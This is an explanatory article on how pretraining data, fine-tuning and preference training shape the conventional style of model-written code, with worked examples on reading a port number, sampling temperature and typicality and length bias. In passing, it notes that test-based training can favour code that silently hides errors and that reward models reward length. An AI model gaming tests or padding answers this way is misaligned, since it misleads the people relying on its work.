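# Why language models write conventional code, and how post-training shapes their coding style

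## Coding conventions and the stages of training a code model

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses them to produce new text. Programmers now write a lot of software with these models, and the resulting code typically has standard names, a comment describing each function, popular libraries, and an error handler around any step that might fail. Most of these habits were coding conventions among human programmers well before the models existed. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models reproduce them, each tied to a different stage of training.

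A coding convention is a choice that most programmers in a community make even though other choices would work. For example, Python accepts both `user_count` and `userCount` as variable names, but most Python programmers write `user_count`. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) define a convention as a restriction on how people write code beyond what the language's grammar requires. They distinguish laws, which a team writes down and enforces, from mores, which are unstated common practices. Programmers easily break mores because they have to read a lot of a project's code to notice them. The study deals with names and layout, but conventions also cover which library a programmer imports and how a function reports a failure.

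The usual reason for having coding conventions is that programmers read code much more often than they write it. *PEP 8* (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001) set out rules for Python's standard library for this reason, and they became the de facto standard for Python code in general. It calls for four spaces per level of indentation, lines of at most 79 characters, and function names in lowercase with underscores. Many such rules are arbitrary. Schwartz's *Style Guides and Rules* describes the practice at Google, where more than 30,000 engineers shared over two billion lines of code. It argues that for choices like indentation, having one answer matters more than which answer it is. When the style is consistent, an engineer who opens an unfamiliar file can focus on what the code does.

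Software teams put effort into maintaining coding conventions. In code review, developers comment on a colleague's change before it joins the shared code. Allamanis and colleagues examined 169 code reviews at Microsoft and found feedback about conventions in 38% of them. In one review, a new class worked, but a reviewer objected that the names `res` and `str` were not descriptive enough, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`.

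Tools now enforce some coding conventions. A linter, such as Pylint for Python, warns wherever source code breaks a rule, while a formatter rewrites the code's layout. Gerrand (2013) reported in *go fmt your code* that about 70% of the public Go packages in a survey already matched the output of gofmt, Go's official formatter. Black formats Python code the same way in every project. People usually say the benefit of formatters is that they end arguments about layout, but Willison (2024) quotes Russ Cox, a longtime leader of the Go project, as saying that they also let other programs edit source code without introducing accidental formatting changes, because an algorithm determines the layout.

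### Convention, idiom, best practice and correctness

An idiom is the form that experienced users of a language expect for a common operation. Allamanis and Sutton (2014), in *Mining Idioms from Source Code*, define it more precisely as a fragment of syntax that recurs across projects and has a single semantic role. Their example is the Java loop `for (int i=0; i<n; i++)`, which steps through an array. Recursion would also work, but an experienced Java programmer would find it strange. Some idioms also protect against bugs. The Android idiom for reading from a database closes the connection to the results in a block that runs even after an error. A programmer who does not know this idiom can write a program that slowly leaks memory.

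A best practice is a choice that programmers recommend because they expect better results from it, such as fewer faults or cheaper maintenance. It would be worth following even if nobody else did, unlike a convention such as four-space indentation, which is useful mainly because other programmers follow it. Correctness is separate from both, and means that a program does what its requirements demand. Tests check only a sample of the required behavior. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed 1,557 distinct model-written programs that had passed every test for their task, and discarded 286 because they implemented the task wrongly.

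These properties often coincide, which is why people run them together, but they can also conflict. Python programmers commonly recommend certain idioms as faster than the plain equivalent. *Faster or Slower?*, *Faster or Slower?* (2023)

 asks in its title, and its measurements of nine idioms give a mixed answer. The speed-ups were evident in small synthetic programs, shrank in code from real projects, and in some cases turned into slowdowns. Idioms can also pack so much into one line that readers struggle with it.

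Conventions also conflict with each other. C++ programmers widely use exceptions, the language's standard mechanism for signalling errors, but Google's C++ rules forbid them. When conventions conflict, Van Rossum and colleagues put consistency within a function or module first, then consistency within the project, then consistency with their own guide. They also warn programmers not to break compatibility with older code just to follow the guide.

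Coding style is everything about a program that can vary while its required behaviour stays the same. Wang and colleagues sorted the style differences they found into 24 types along five dimensions: formatting, naming and comments, the form of individual statements, control flow, and fault tolerance. Fault tolerance fits the definition least well, because code that handles errors differently behaves differently once an error occurs.

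### Reading a port number in three ways

A server program needs a port, the number by which the operating system directs incoming network connections to the right program. Suppose that it takes the port from a settings file, and that `settings` holds the file's entries as text. Version (a) is a single fail-fast line, meaning code that stops with an error as soon as something is wrong:

```python
port = int(settings["port"])
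```

Version (b) validates the value and explains any problem:

```python
def read_port(settings):
    text = settings.get("port", "")
    if not text.isdecimal() or not 1 <= int(text) <= 65535:
        raise ValueError(f"port must be a whole number from 1 to 65535, got {text!r}")
    return int(text)
```

Version (c) is defensive code, which catches errors and carries on, here with a fallback value:

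```python
def read_port(settings):
    try:
        return int(settings["port"])
    except Exception:
        return 8080
```

If the file contains `9090`, every version produces 9090, so a test that uses only valid files passes every version. If an administrator types `9O90`, with a capital letter O in place of the first zero, the one-line version stops with Python's own message, `invalid literal for int() with base 10: '9O90'`. The validating version stops with a message that names the setting and the permitted range. The fallback version starts the server on port 8080 and prints nothing.

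Whether the fallback version passes a test of this case depends on what the test's author chose to check. It fails if the test requires an error. If the test checks only that the server starts, only the fallback version passes, a possibility that matters later for training on tests.

A reviewer can weigh things that no test covers. The single line may be enough for a script that one person runs, and the validation may be clutter, but a reviewer would probably ask for the validation in a server that strangers will configure. The reviewer can also object to the fallback version by citing PEP 8, where van Rossum and colleagues advise programmers to name the specific exceptions they expect and keep the guarded code short to avoid masking bugs. If the programmer mistypes the key as `settings["prot"]`, for example, the function returns 8080 for every settings file and no error appears. Python also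 allows an even broader handler, an `except:` that names no exception. Galindo Salgado and Cannon (2024) proposed in *PEP 760* that the language reject it, then withdrew the proposal, so avoiding it remains a convention.

The user on call, who has to restore the service when it breaks at night, has the strongest reason to dislike the fallback. The server is running, but clients that connect to port 9090 get no answer and the log doesn't show why. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, measured the harm from a related fault, a bad setting that a program doesn't check at start-up and that surfaces only later. At one large US storage company, such errors made up 47.6% of customers' configuration issues but 75% of the high-severity ones, and they took longer to diagnose. In the port example, the program does read the setting immediately,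 but it discards the evidence of the error, so the person on call is in much the same position. The validating version is best for that person, though the one-line version is tolerable.

Whether the versions differ in style or in correctness depends on the requirements. If nobody specified what should happen to a malformed value, the difference is stylistic. If the server must reject a malformed value, the fallback version is wrong. If the server must start on 8080 whenever it cannot read the setting, only the fallback version is correct. A middle course, `int(settings.get("port", 8080))`, supplies a default when the entry is missing but still raises an error on `9O90`.

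### What signal each training stage supplies

Models read and write text in tokens, short units such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the probability of each token. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text and code, and training raises the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

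All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example requests paired with answers to imitate, and train the model to predict each next token of those answers. In preference training, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people, or a reward model trained to predict people's judgements, rank them. The ranking is the training signal. In reinforcement learning from tests, the model writes a program, and an automatic scoring process called a grader runs tests on it. The training signal is the test result, often a single pass or fail for the whole program. This is the best-known case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This order of stages is typical, but developers can repeat or mix them.

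For the port-reading function, the model learns from the versions people wrote in public files during pretraining, and from the version in an example answer during SFT. Preference training adds a judgement that one version is better than another, and reinforcement learning from tests adds whether a version passed or failed.

Instructions come after training, when somebody uses the model. A developer can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's request. In *Show and Tell*, for example, Bohr (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt that included the sentence "Write the minimum code that works." Such a sentence changes the text on which the model's next-token probabilities depend, without changing the model's weights.

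### Token probabilities and sampling

The probability that a model assigns to a whole program is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Years before chat assistants existed, Allamanis and colleagues used this probability to measure how conventional code is. They trained a small language model on a project's code, scored each snippet by its average log probability per token, and suggested a new name wherever an alternative scored sufficiently higher. They sent 18 patches based on these suggestions to open-source projects, which accepted 14. A high score means that a snippet resembles the training code, which may itself be bad.

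To generate a program, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Suppose that after the word `except` a model gives `Exception` a probability of 60%, `ValueError` 30% and `KeyError` 10%. The software can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, making the most likely token even more likely, and close to zero the software picks `Exception` practically every time. Because the draws are random, one program is weak evidence of a model's habits. Wang and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each model, at a temperature of 0.8.

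### Syntactic and semantic similarity

Comparing many programs requires a decision about what counts as alike. Syntactic similarity is likeness of the literal text: names, calls, layout. Semantic similarity is likeness of what programs do and the approach they take, however their authors worded them. Here are two short programs:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
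        result += price
    return result
```

```python
def add_up(xs):
    return sum(xs)
```

The two programs return the same answer for any list of whole numbers, and both get it by adding the items one after another. Their semantic similarity is high, though they share hardly any text. Changing `+=` to `-=` in `total` alters only one character, but the new program returns a different answer for almost every list.

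Programs can produce the same answers using different approaches. To find out whether a list contains duplicates, a program can sort the list and compare neighbouring items, or it can go through the list once and remember every item it has seen. Programs of either kind could fully follow PEP 8. Comparing only their outputs would not distinguish them, but comparing their algorithms would.

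## Completion models and their training data, 2021–2023

The earliest explanation for conventional code is that a language model writes whatever is common in its training data. This explanation requires code to be repetitive. After `for(i=0;i<10`, for instance, a programmer almost always types `;i++){`. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) measured how repetitive code is using n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in training text.

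Their measure was cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. For a program of n tokens it is

H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to token aᵢ after the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/4 contributes 2 bits to the sum, and one with probability 1/256 contributes 8. Hindle and colleagues stripped the comments from ten Java projects, trained a model on 90% of each project's lines and tested it on the other 10%. They did the same with English text. English levelled off at just under 8 bits per token, while code fell below 2 bits in some cases.

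Java's much simpler grammar does not fully explain why it is more predictable than English. When the researchers tested models across projects, every project was easier to predict from its own code than from any other project's. If grammar were the only source of regularity, a model trained on one project would have predicted the others just as well. Much of the repetition therefore comes from a project's own vocabulary and habits, so a model can predict the next line better if it has seen the surrounding files.

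### Codex and flawed prompts

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), working mainly at OpenAI, applied next-token prediction to code on a far larger scale in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They built Codex by further training GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Codex was a completion model, so a programmer supplied the beginning of a file and the model continued it. Its descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

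The team filtered the data only lightly, removing files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. This reduced the data from 179 GB to 159 GB. Ordinary bad code stayed in, along with programmers' comments. When the team trained a related model to write descriptions of functions, its output included "I just found this function online."

Chen and colleagues also tested how mistakes in the preceding text affect the code a model writes. They wrote a subtly wrong solution, with faults such as off-by-one errors, to each of 30 problems from HumanEval, their benchmark of 164 short Python problems with tests. They then gave Codex other problems from the benchmark, each preceded by three solved examples that were either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment that told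 Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

Codex did better on the same problems after correct examples, so it was able to solve more of them than it did after buggy ones. Chen and colleagues thought this was because the model continues text the way its training data would, and so completes "confused code with confused code". They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples hurt performance much simply by being unusual, since GitHub has plenty of code with such bugs. The experiment measured errors, but the same reasoning applies to style. A completion model should match the style of the file it continues, whether the file is tidy or has cryptic names and no comments.

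### How a majority becomes a rule

When the prompt gives no hint of a style, the model can rely only on how common each style is overall. If 60% of programmers write `user_count` and 40% write `userCount`, and the model has learned these shares exactly, sampling at temperature 1 reproduces them. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the share of `user_count` to 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%.

| Temperature | `user_count` | `userCount` |
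|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% |

Low temperatures make sense for a tool that shows one suggestion. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best when the model had a single attempt at each problem. With 100 attempts, 0.8 worked best, because variety raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. At 0.2, a habit that 60% of programmers share appears 88% of the time, whether or not it is the better choice. If the software always takes the most likely option, the habit appears every time.

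A solution's probability carries some information about whether it is correct. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions passed the tests for 37.7% of problems with a single attempt. When it generated 100 solutions per problem, the one with the highest average log probability per token passed for 44.5% of problems. The choice between names like `user_count` and `userCount` doesn't affect whether a solution passes such tests.

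### Removing duplicates

A model's coding style depends on how common a habit is in the training text, and copying can make that very different from how common the habit is among programmers. If ten thousand projects contain the same copied file, its author's habits count ten thousand times. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories to build *The Stack*, an open dataset, and found that only about 10% of the 51.76 billion files were unique.

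Exact copies are easy to find, but a project may change one line of a file it has copied. Kocetkov and colleagues therefore compared the sets of tokens in each pair of candidate files using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens the files share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two files share 90 distinct tokens and 10 more occur in only one of them, their similarity is 0.9, above the 0.85 threshold for a near-duplicate. Comparing every possible pair would take far too long, so the team first used MinHash to compute a short signature for each file and grouped files whose signatures largely agreed.

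Among permissively licensed files, 38.6% were near-duplicates, and they made up 53.7% of the volume. Removing near-duplicates from the Python training data of small models, with 350 million weights, raised the share of HumanEval problems solved at least once in 100 attempts from 27.21% to 37.00%, and the share solved in one attempt from 10.99% to 13.94%. Removing copies should also reduce the influence of widely copied templates relative to code that people wrote independently, though this effect on style is an inference.

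### Filtering by stars, comments and file type

Dataset builders also tried to select better code, often using GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, as a proxy for quality. The Pile, an earlier training corpus, took its GitHub code from repositories with more than 100 stars, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022). In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a lower threshold by training models on Python, Java and JavaScript files from repositories with at least five stars. Scores on two benchmarks fell by 3–6%. The filter had removed over 60% of the data, which could have caused the drop. But the gap appeared early in training, so the team concluded that the quality of the remaining data was also a cause.

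A filter on comments did slightly better. Ben Allal and colleagues dropped files in which comments made up less than 1% or more than 80% of the text, about 20% of the data by volume. HumanEval scores rose by 0–2%, although scores on the other benchmark fell in some cases. Removing near-duplicates more strictly raised scores by 1–4%. The final SantaCoder model was trained on data filtered both ways. The comment filter affects style directly because it removed every file without comments, which made up about 20% of the Python and Java files and 45% of the JavaScript files.

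In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) prepared data for a larger model from the same open collaboration, BigCode. Eighteen volunteers inspected samples from 300 file types, and the team excluded 36 types as a result. Scripts then removed XML files with misleading extensions, files containing mostly numbers, web pages with little visible text, and most JSON and YAML data files. After the team removed near-duplicates, these and the remaining cleaning steps cut HTML from 147 GB to 29 GB, but Python only from 64.3 GB to 60.4 GB, with less than 1% of Python files lost. The filters therefore mostly removed data stored in Python code files and left untidy programs alone. Java made up 11% of the resulting mixture and Python 8%, so volume alone may not explain later models' preference for Python.

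### Textbook-quality data

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, selected training data much more aggressively for their model phi-1. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 Python samples for "educational value" to a student learning basic coding, then trained a classifier to predict the ratings. They used it to cut a collection of over 35 billion tokens to about 6 billion. Their example of a highly rated file contains short functions that compute distances, most with a one-line description. Their example of a low-rated file is the set-up code of an editor plug-in, a long run of assignments that means little without the rest of the project.

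A model with 350 million parameters solved 12.19% of HumanEval problems in one attempt after training on the unfiltered data. On the filtered data, it reached 17.68% with less than half as many training steps. Adding synthetic textbooks that mixed explanations with code, all written by GPT-3.5, raised its score to 20.12%. The full phi-1 model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 29% after pretraining. Fine-tuning on a small set of exercises and solutions, also written by GPT-3.5, raised this to 50.6%.

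In the exercise that Gunasekar and colleagues reproduce, the function has a stated type for each input, its description lists the parameters and the return value, and a variable is named `valid_letters`. A model trained on such text picks up the habits of the assistant that wrote it, including any acquired in post-training. Synthetic data can also be monotonous. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that language models tend to "follow the most probable or common paths", so a plain request for exercises yields the same few ideas. To counter this, they varied the topics and intended readers of the textbooks, and the function names in the exercises.

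All these gains are in passed tests. The teams did not measure whether their models also wrote tidier code, though it is reasonable to expect this because they selected documented, self-contained examples.

### What developers disclose about newer models

Newer datasets have replaced those of 2022 and 2023, but developers still use the earlier methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose code data came from Stack-Edu, a subset of The Stack's successor filtered for educational content. *IMU-1* (2026) describes training a small model on Python files that scored above 3.75 on the Stack-Edu classifier, then raising the threshold to 4.1 for the next stage. In *Seed-Coder* (2025), preprocessing, including deduplication, cut the raw GitHub data by about 98%. A language model then scored the remaining files for quality, replacing hand-written rules.

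The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a further training stage between pretraining and post-training, which used trillions of tokens and included code in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion tokens came from whole repositories, so that the model could learn how files depend on each other. The team also had an older Qwen model rewrite web pages about programming and related subjects as clean, structured documents. This raised the score on EvalPlus, a benchmark of short programs, from 54.38 to 63.09. Most of the data was still natural, because the team found that heavy use of synthetic data could make a model's responses less varied.

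Developers now also train on the edit history of projects, which brings back the problem of duplicates. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, sampled 306 public repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Removing near-duplicates reduces this to about two. The widely used script that Chopra tested ignores dates when choosing which version to keep, and it kept an old version of about half of all files. When the script was given the newest versions first, the share of files whose current version was kept rose from 40–52% to 94%. Chopra did not train models on the results, but if a project has since changed its conventions, a model trained on an old version will learn the previous ones.

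### Shared data and what it leaves unexplained

Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, suggest that code from different models looks alike partly because many developers train on the same public code. They also suggest that most models have similar architectures and that the contest problems in the paper's data allow few valid solutions. They tested none of these hypotheses. The training data of open models does overlap, as the repeated use of Stack-Edu and its classifier shows, but this may not be the main cause of the similarity.

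Shared training data explains less well how models' code differs from people's. Chauhan and Nur trained a detector that separated human from machine code almost perfectly on familiar kinds of program, and less well on new languages and domains. If a model reproduced its training data exactly, such a detector could not distinguish its code from human code.

Models' code often looks tidier than human code. *code_transformed* (2025) compared human and model-written solutions using a maintainability index, a score based on a program's size and complexity. The human solutions scored lowest in C and C++ and second lowest in Python. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports an average index of 67.21 for code from CodeLlama-7B and 57.74 for human code. The human programs were longer, which lowers the index, so length may explain part of the gap. *MultiAIGCD*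 (2025), which compared six models with people on the same problems, also found that human programs were longer, despite assistants' reputation for long-winded code. The human programs also included more outliers in length and number of comments.

Sampling at a low temperature suppresses rare choices, so it cannot turn a minority habit into a common one. If only 20% of the functions in the training data had a description, the model would describe about 6% of its functions at temperature 0.5, and none if it always took the most likely option. An assistant that describes nearly every function must have learned to do so in some other way.

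The training data could still be responsible if the prompt steers the model toward the tidier code in it. A clearly worded request is more like a tutorial than an average repository, and most functions in tutorials may well have descriptions. The Codex experiment makes this plausible because the quality of the prompt affected the quality of the code. Alternatively, post-training may have added the habit. Researchers began to distinguish between these explanations in 2026 with experiments on base models.

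## Instruction tuning and preference training, 2022–2024

A base model given the prompt "Write a function that reverses a list" may continue with a second exercise, because many web pages list exercises one after another. In 2022 developers began training models to answer such requests instead. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's answers, and trained versions of GPT-3 on both. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

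An assistant asked for code in one sentence of English has no surrounding file to match, so it needs a default style, which post-training can supply.

### Example answers from people and from stronger models

Skilled programmers' time is expensive, so some model developers looked for answers that people had already written. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) used commits, which are saved changes to a project, each with a short message. A message such as "Reject ports above 65535" can serve as a request, with the changed code as the answer. The team kept about 2 gigabytes from 4 terabytes of commits, selecting those whose messages resembled instructions. The answers in such a dataset reflect the habits of many programmers.

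Other teams had a stronger model write the answers, which was cheaper and soon became common. Code Alpaca (2023) consisted of about 20,000 requests with answers from a single OpenAI model. *WizardCoder* (Luo et al., 2023) enlarged it with a method called Evol-Instruct, in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote the requests to make them harder, for example by adding a constraint, demanding a faster algorithm or including misleading, faulty code. After SFT on about 78,000 examples, StarCoder's score on HumanEval rose from 33.6% to 57.3%.

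Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, worried that requests generated from a small set of seeds would resemble each other. Their method, OSS-Instruct, gives GPT-3.5 a random fragment of open-source code, one to fifteen lines long, and prompts it to write and solve a problem inspired by the fragment. Training on 75,000 such examples raised the HumanEval score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama from 37.8% to 60.4%.

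Both methods make the problems more varied, but a single model still writes all the solutions, including the names, comments and error handling in them.

### How one teacher's habits spread

Researchers call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. SFT trains the student to assign high probability to the teacher's tokens, and the average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If 20% of functions in public code have a description but the teacher describes 95% of its functions, a student that fits the teacher's answers perfectly will also describe 95%, whatever its base model did. If ten companies train on answers from the same teacher, their assistants will share the habit even if their pretraining data had nothing in common. The shared habits can include ones that the teacher acquired in its own preference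 training, as with the exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1.

A few thousand examples may be enough to give a model a habit. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Most developers of coding assistants do not publish the example answers they train on, so outsiders cannot trace those assistants' coding habits in the same way.

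*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can raise or lower the diversity of a model's output, bringing it closer to that of the training examples, depending on the model and the data. The conversation format may also affect diversity. Assistants receive requests inside a fixed template that marks who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these markers make answers to open-ended requests, including story completion, more alike, even at high temperatures.

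### How preference training changes the shares

Preference training usually begins with a reward model, which gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). Developers fit the scores to people's choices by assuming that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

They then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Because a model can drift into strange text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is the model before this stage. The aim is to find the probabilities π that maximise

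average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β · log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x). With this in place of r, the quantity to maximise becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its largest, zero, when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

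If several answers have the same score, this kind of training leaves their relative shares unchanged, but a difference in score can change them greatly. Suppose the reference model writes descriptions for 20% of its functions, so the odds are 1 to 4. To reach 95%, or 19 to 1, the odds must rise by a factor of 76, which takes a score advantage of about 4.3β. Preference training can thus make a minority habit nearly universal, which sampling at a low temperature cannot do.

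### When raters favour the familiar

Many choices in code are ties, because the alternatives work equally well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that training sharpens the shares even then, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias, and they use the base model's own log probability as the measure of familiarity. The score becomes

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

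Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the request. In the solution above, ε cancels because it affects every answer equally. The middle term contributes exp[(α/β) · log π_ref(y|x)], which is π_ref(y|x) raised to the power α/β. The result is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose a function adds up prices, and the reference model calls the running sum `result` in 60% of programs, `total` in 30% and `acc` in 10%. If the names are equally useful, only the power changes their shares. When α/β is 1, the shares are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescaled to about 78%, 20% and 2%.

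| α/β | `result` | `total` | `acc` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |

A temperature of 0.5 would produce the same shares as the third row. But after preference training, the sharpening is in the model's weights, so it appears even at a temperature of 1. If the software also samples at 0.5, the shares for this single choice become those in the last row.

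Since the formula applies to whole answers, small preferences add up. If a program has five independent choices, each with a 60% and a 40% option, the reference model takes the majority option all five times in 8% of programs. When α/β is 1, this rises to 16%.

Typicality bias works against habits that start out rare. With α/β at 1, raising the share of functions with descriptions from 20% to 95% requires a true advantage of about 5.7β, compared with 4.3β without the bias. The bias can therefore explain why a common name becomes more common, but not why assistants describe functions that most programmers leave undescribed. That habit must come from the example answers or from raters who like descriptions.

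### Evidence for typicality bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's average log probability per token under two base models. They then fitted the model of raters' choices above to see whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer whose average log probability was one standard deviation higher had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

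The team also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Language models had chosen the preferred answers in one of these datasets, so automated raters may have the bias too.

These estimates cannot go straight into the formula, because they use the average log probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 200 in the total. The two measures can also rank answers differently, because each additional token lowers the total, so a bias toward high total probability would favour short answers. The value of 1 for α/β in the example is therefore only an illustration.

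Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A familiar phrasing may be easier to read, so raters who prefer it may be responding partly to a real advantage. This seems especially likely for code, where familiar names save a reader effort. The datasets consist mainly of summaries and general assistant answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate the bias separately for programs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, since even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would include their preference for conventional text.

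The less common answers partly survive in the model. Zhang and colleagues asked assistants for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap in simulated survey answers and traces it to instruction training.

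### Length bias

Raters and reward models also favour long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models with 7 billion weights on three sets of preferences: people's judgements of answers to general questions, technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by users' votes, and automatically generated conversations. In each set, the preferred answer was longer in more than half of the pairs, and the models' answers became longer during preference training.

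The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. An automated judge built from language models compared the resulting answers with those of the SFT model.

| Preference data | Longer answer preferred | Mean tokens before → after training | Wins with the reward model | Wins with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 58% | 56% |
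| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 63% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as rewarding the learned preferences. The judge may be biased toward long answers, but this does not explain the whole result. On the general questions, the model trained to maximize the length reward gave answers averaging 118 tokens, and these won more often than the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, which averaged 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the reference model prevented padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to produce longer answers.

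On the Stack Exchange data, the closest of the three datasets to programming, about half of the improvement in reward was unrelated to length, compared with 2% on the general questions. The answers were already close to the length limit before training, so there was less room to raise the reward by lengthening them. When the researchers balanced the Stack Exchange pairs so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the trained model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the judge preferred its answers 57% of the time.

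A bias toward length could plausibly explain comments and explanations in model-written code. If the required behaviour is fixed, describing the program is one of the easiest ways to lengthen it, and extra checks and error handlers also add lines. For example, a reward model that rewards length would score either of the longer functions for reading a port number above the single-line version, whether the function reports a bad value or hides it. However, Singhal and colleagues did not test code quality, and the comparisons in which people wrote longer programs than models show that post-training does not make every program long.

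### Conventional code that is not idiomatic

Wang and colleagues, whose 24 types of style difference are described above, compared five models' programs with human solutions to 230 Python tasks in CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects. Four of the models were base models: Code Llama 7B (August 2023), two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder (November 2023) and StarCoder2 7B (February 2024). Only GPT-4 (March 2023) had post-training, so the study mostly shows what models write before post-training.

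Three experienced Python programmers compared each program with the human solution line by line, without knowing which model had written it. They disagreed on 37.6% of labels before discussion, so the exact counts depend partly on judgement. Among the base models, the share of correct programs that differed in style from the human solution ranged from 66.2% for Code Llama to 89.9% for the larger DeepSeek-Coder.

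The programs differed most often in which functions they called. Some human solutions used a helper function from the project, while the model used one built into Python. In one task, the project had its own function for checking the start of a file name, but the model called Python's `startswith`. The model's choice is more conventional for Python as a whole but departs from the project's convention, probably because the model had not seen the helper function.

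Other differences show that conventional code need not be idiomatic. To build a list, the human programmers tended to use a list comprehension, a compact form that experienced Python users expect. The models more often created an empty list and added items one at a time in a loop:

```python
ports = []
for text in values:
    ports.append(int(text))
```

The idiomatic version is a single line, `ports = [int(text) for text in values]`. Similarly, one model wrote extra code to avoid reading past the end of a list, although Python's slicing already handles that case. Code Llama also called `getchildren()`, a function for reading XML that Python's developers deprecated in version 3.2 and removed in 3.9.

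Such calls probably come from old code in the training data. In *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested seven models with 28,125 prompts covering 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements. They traced the deprecated calls to old code the models had learned from. A function that was standard for ten years can appear more often than its replacement in public code long after it is deprecated.

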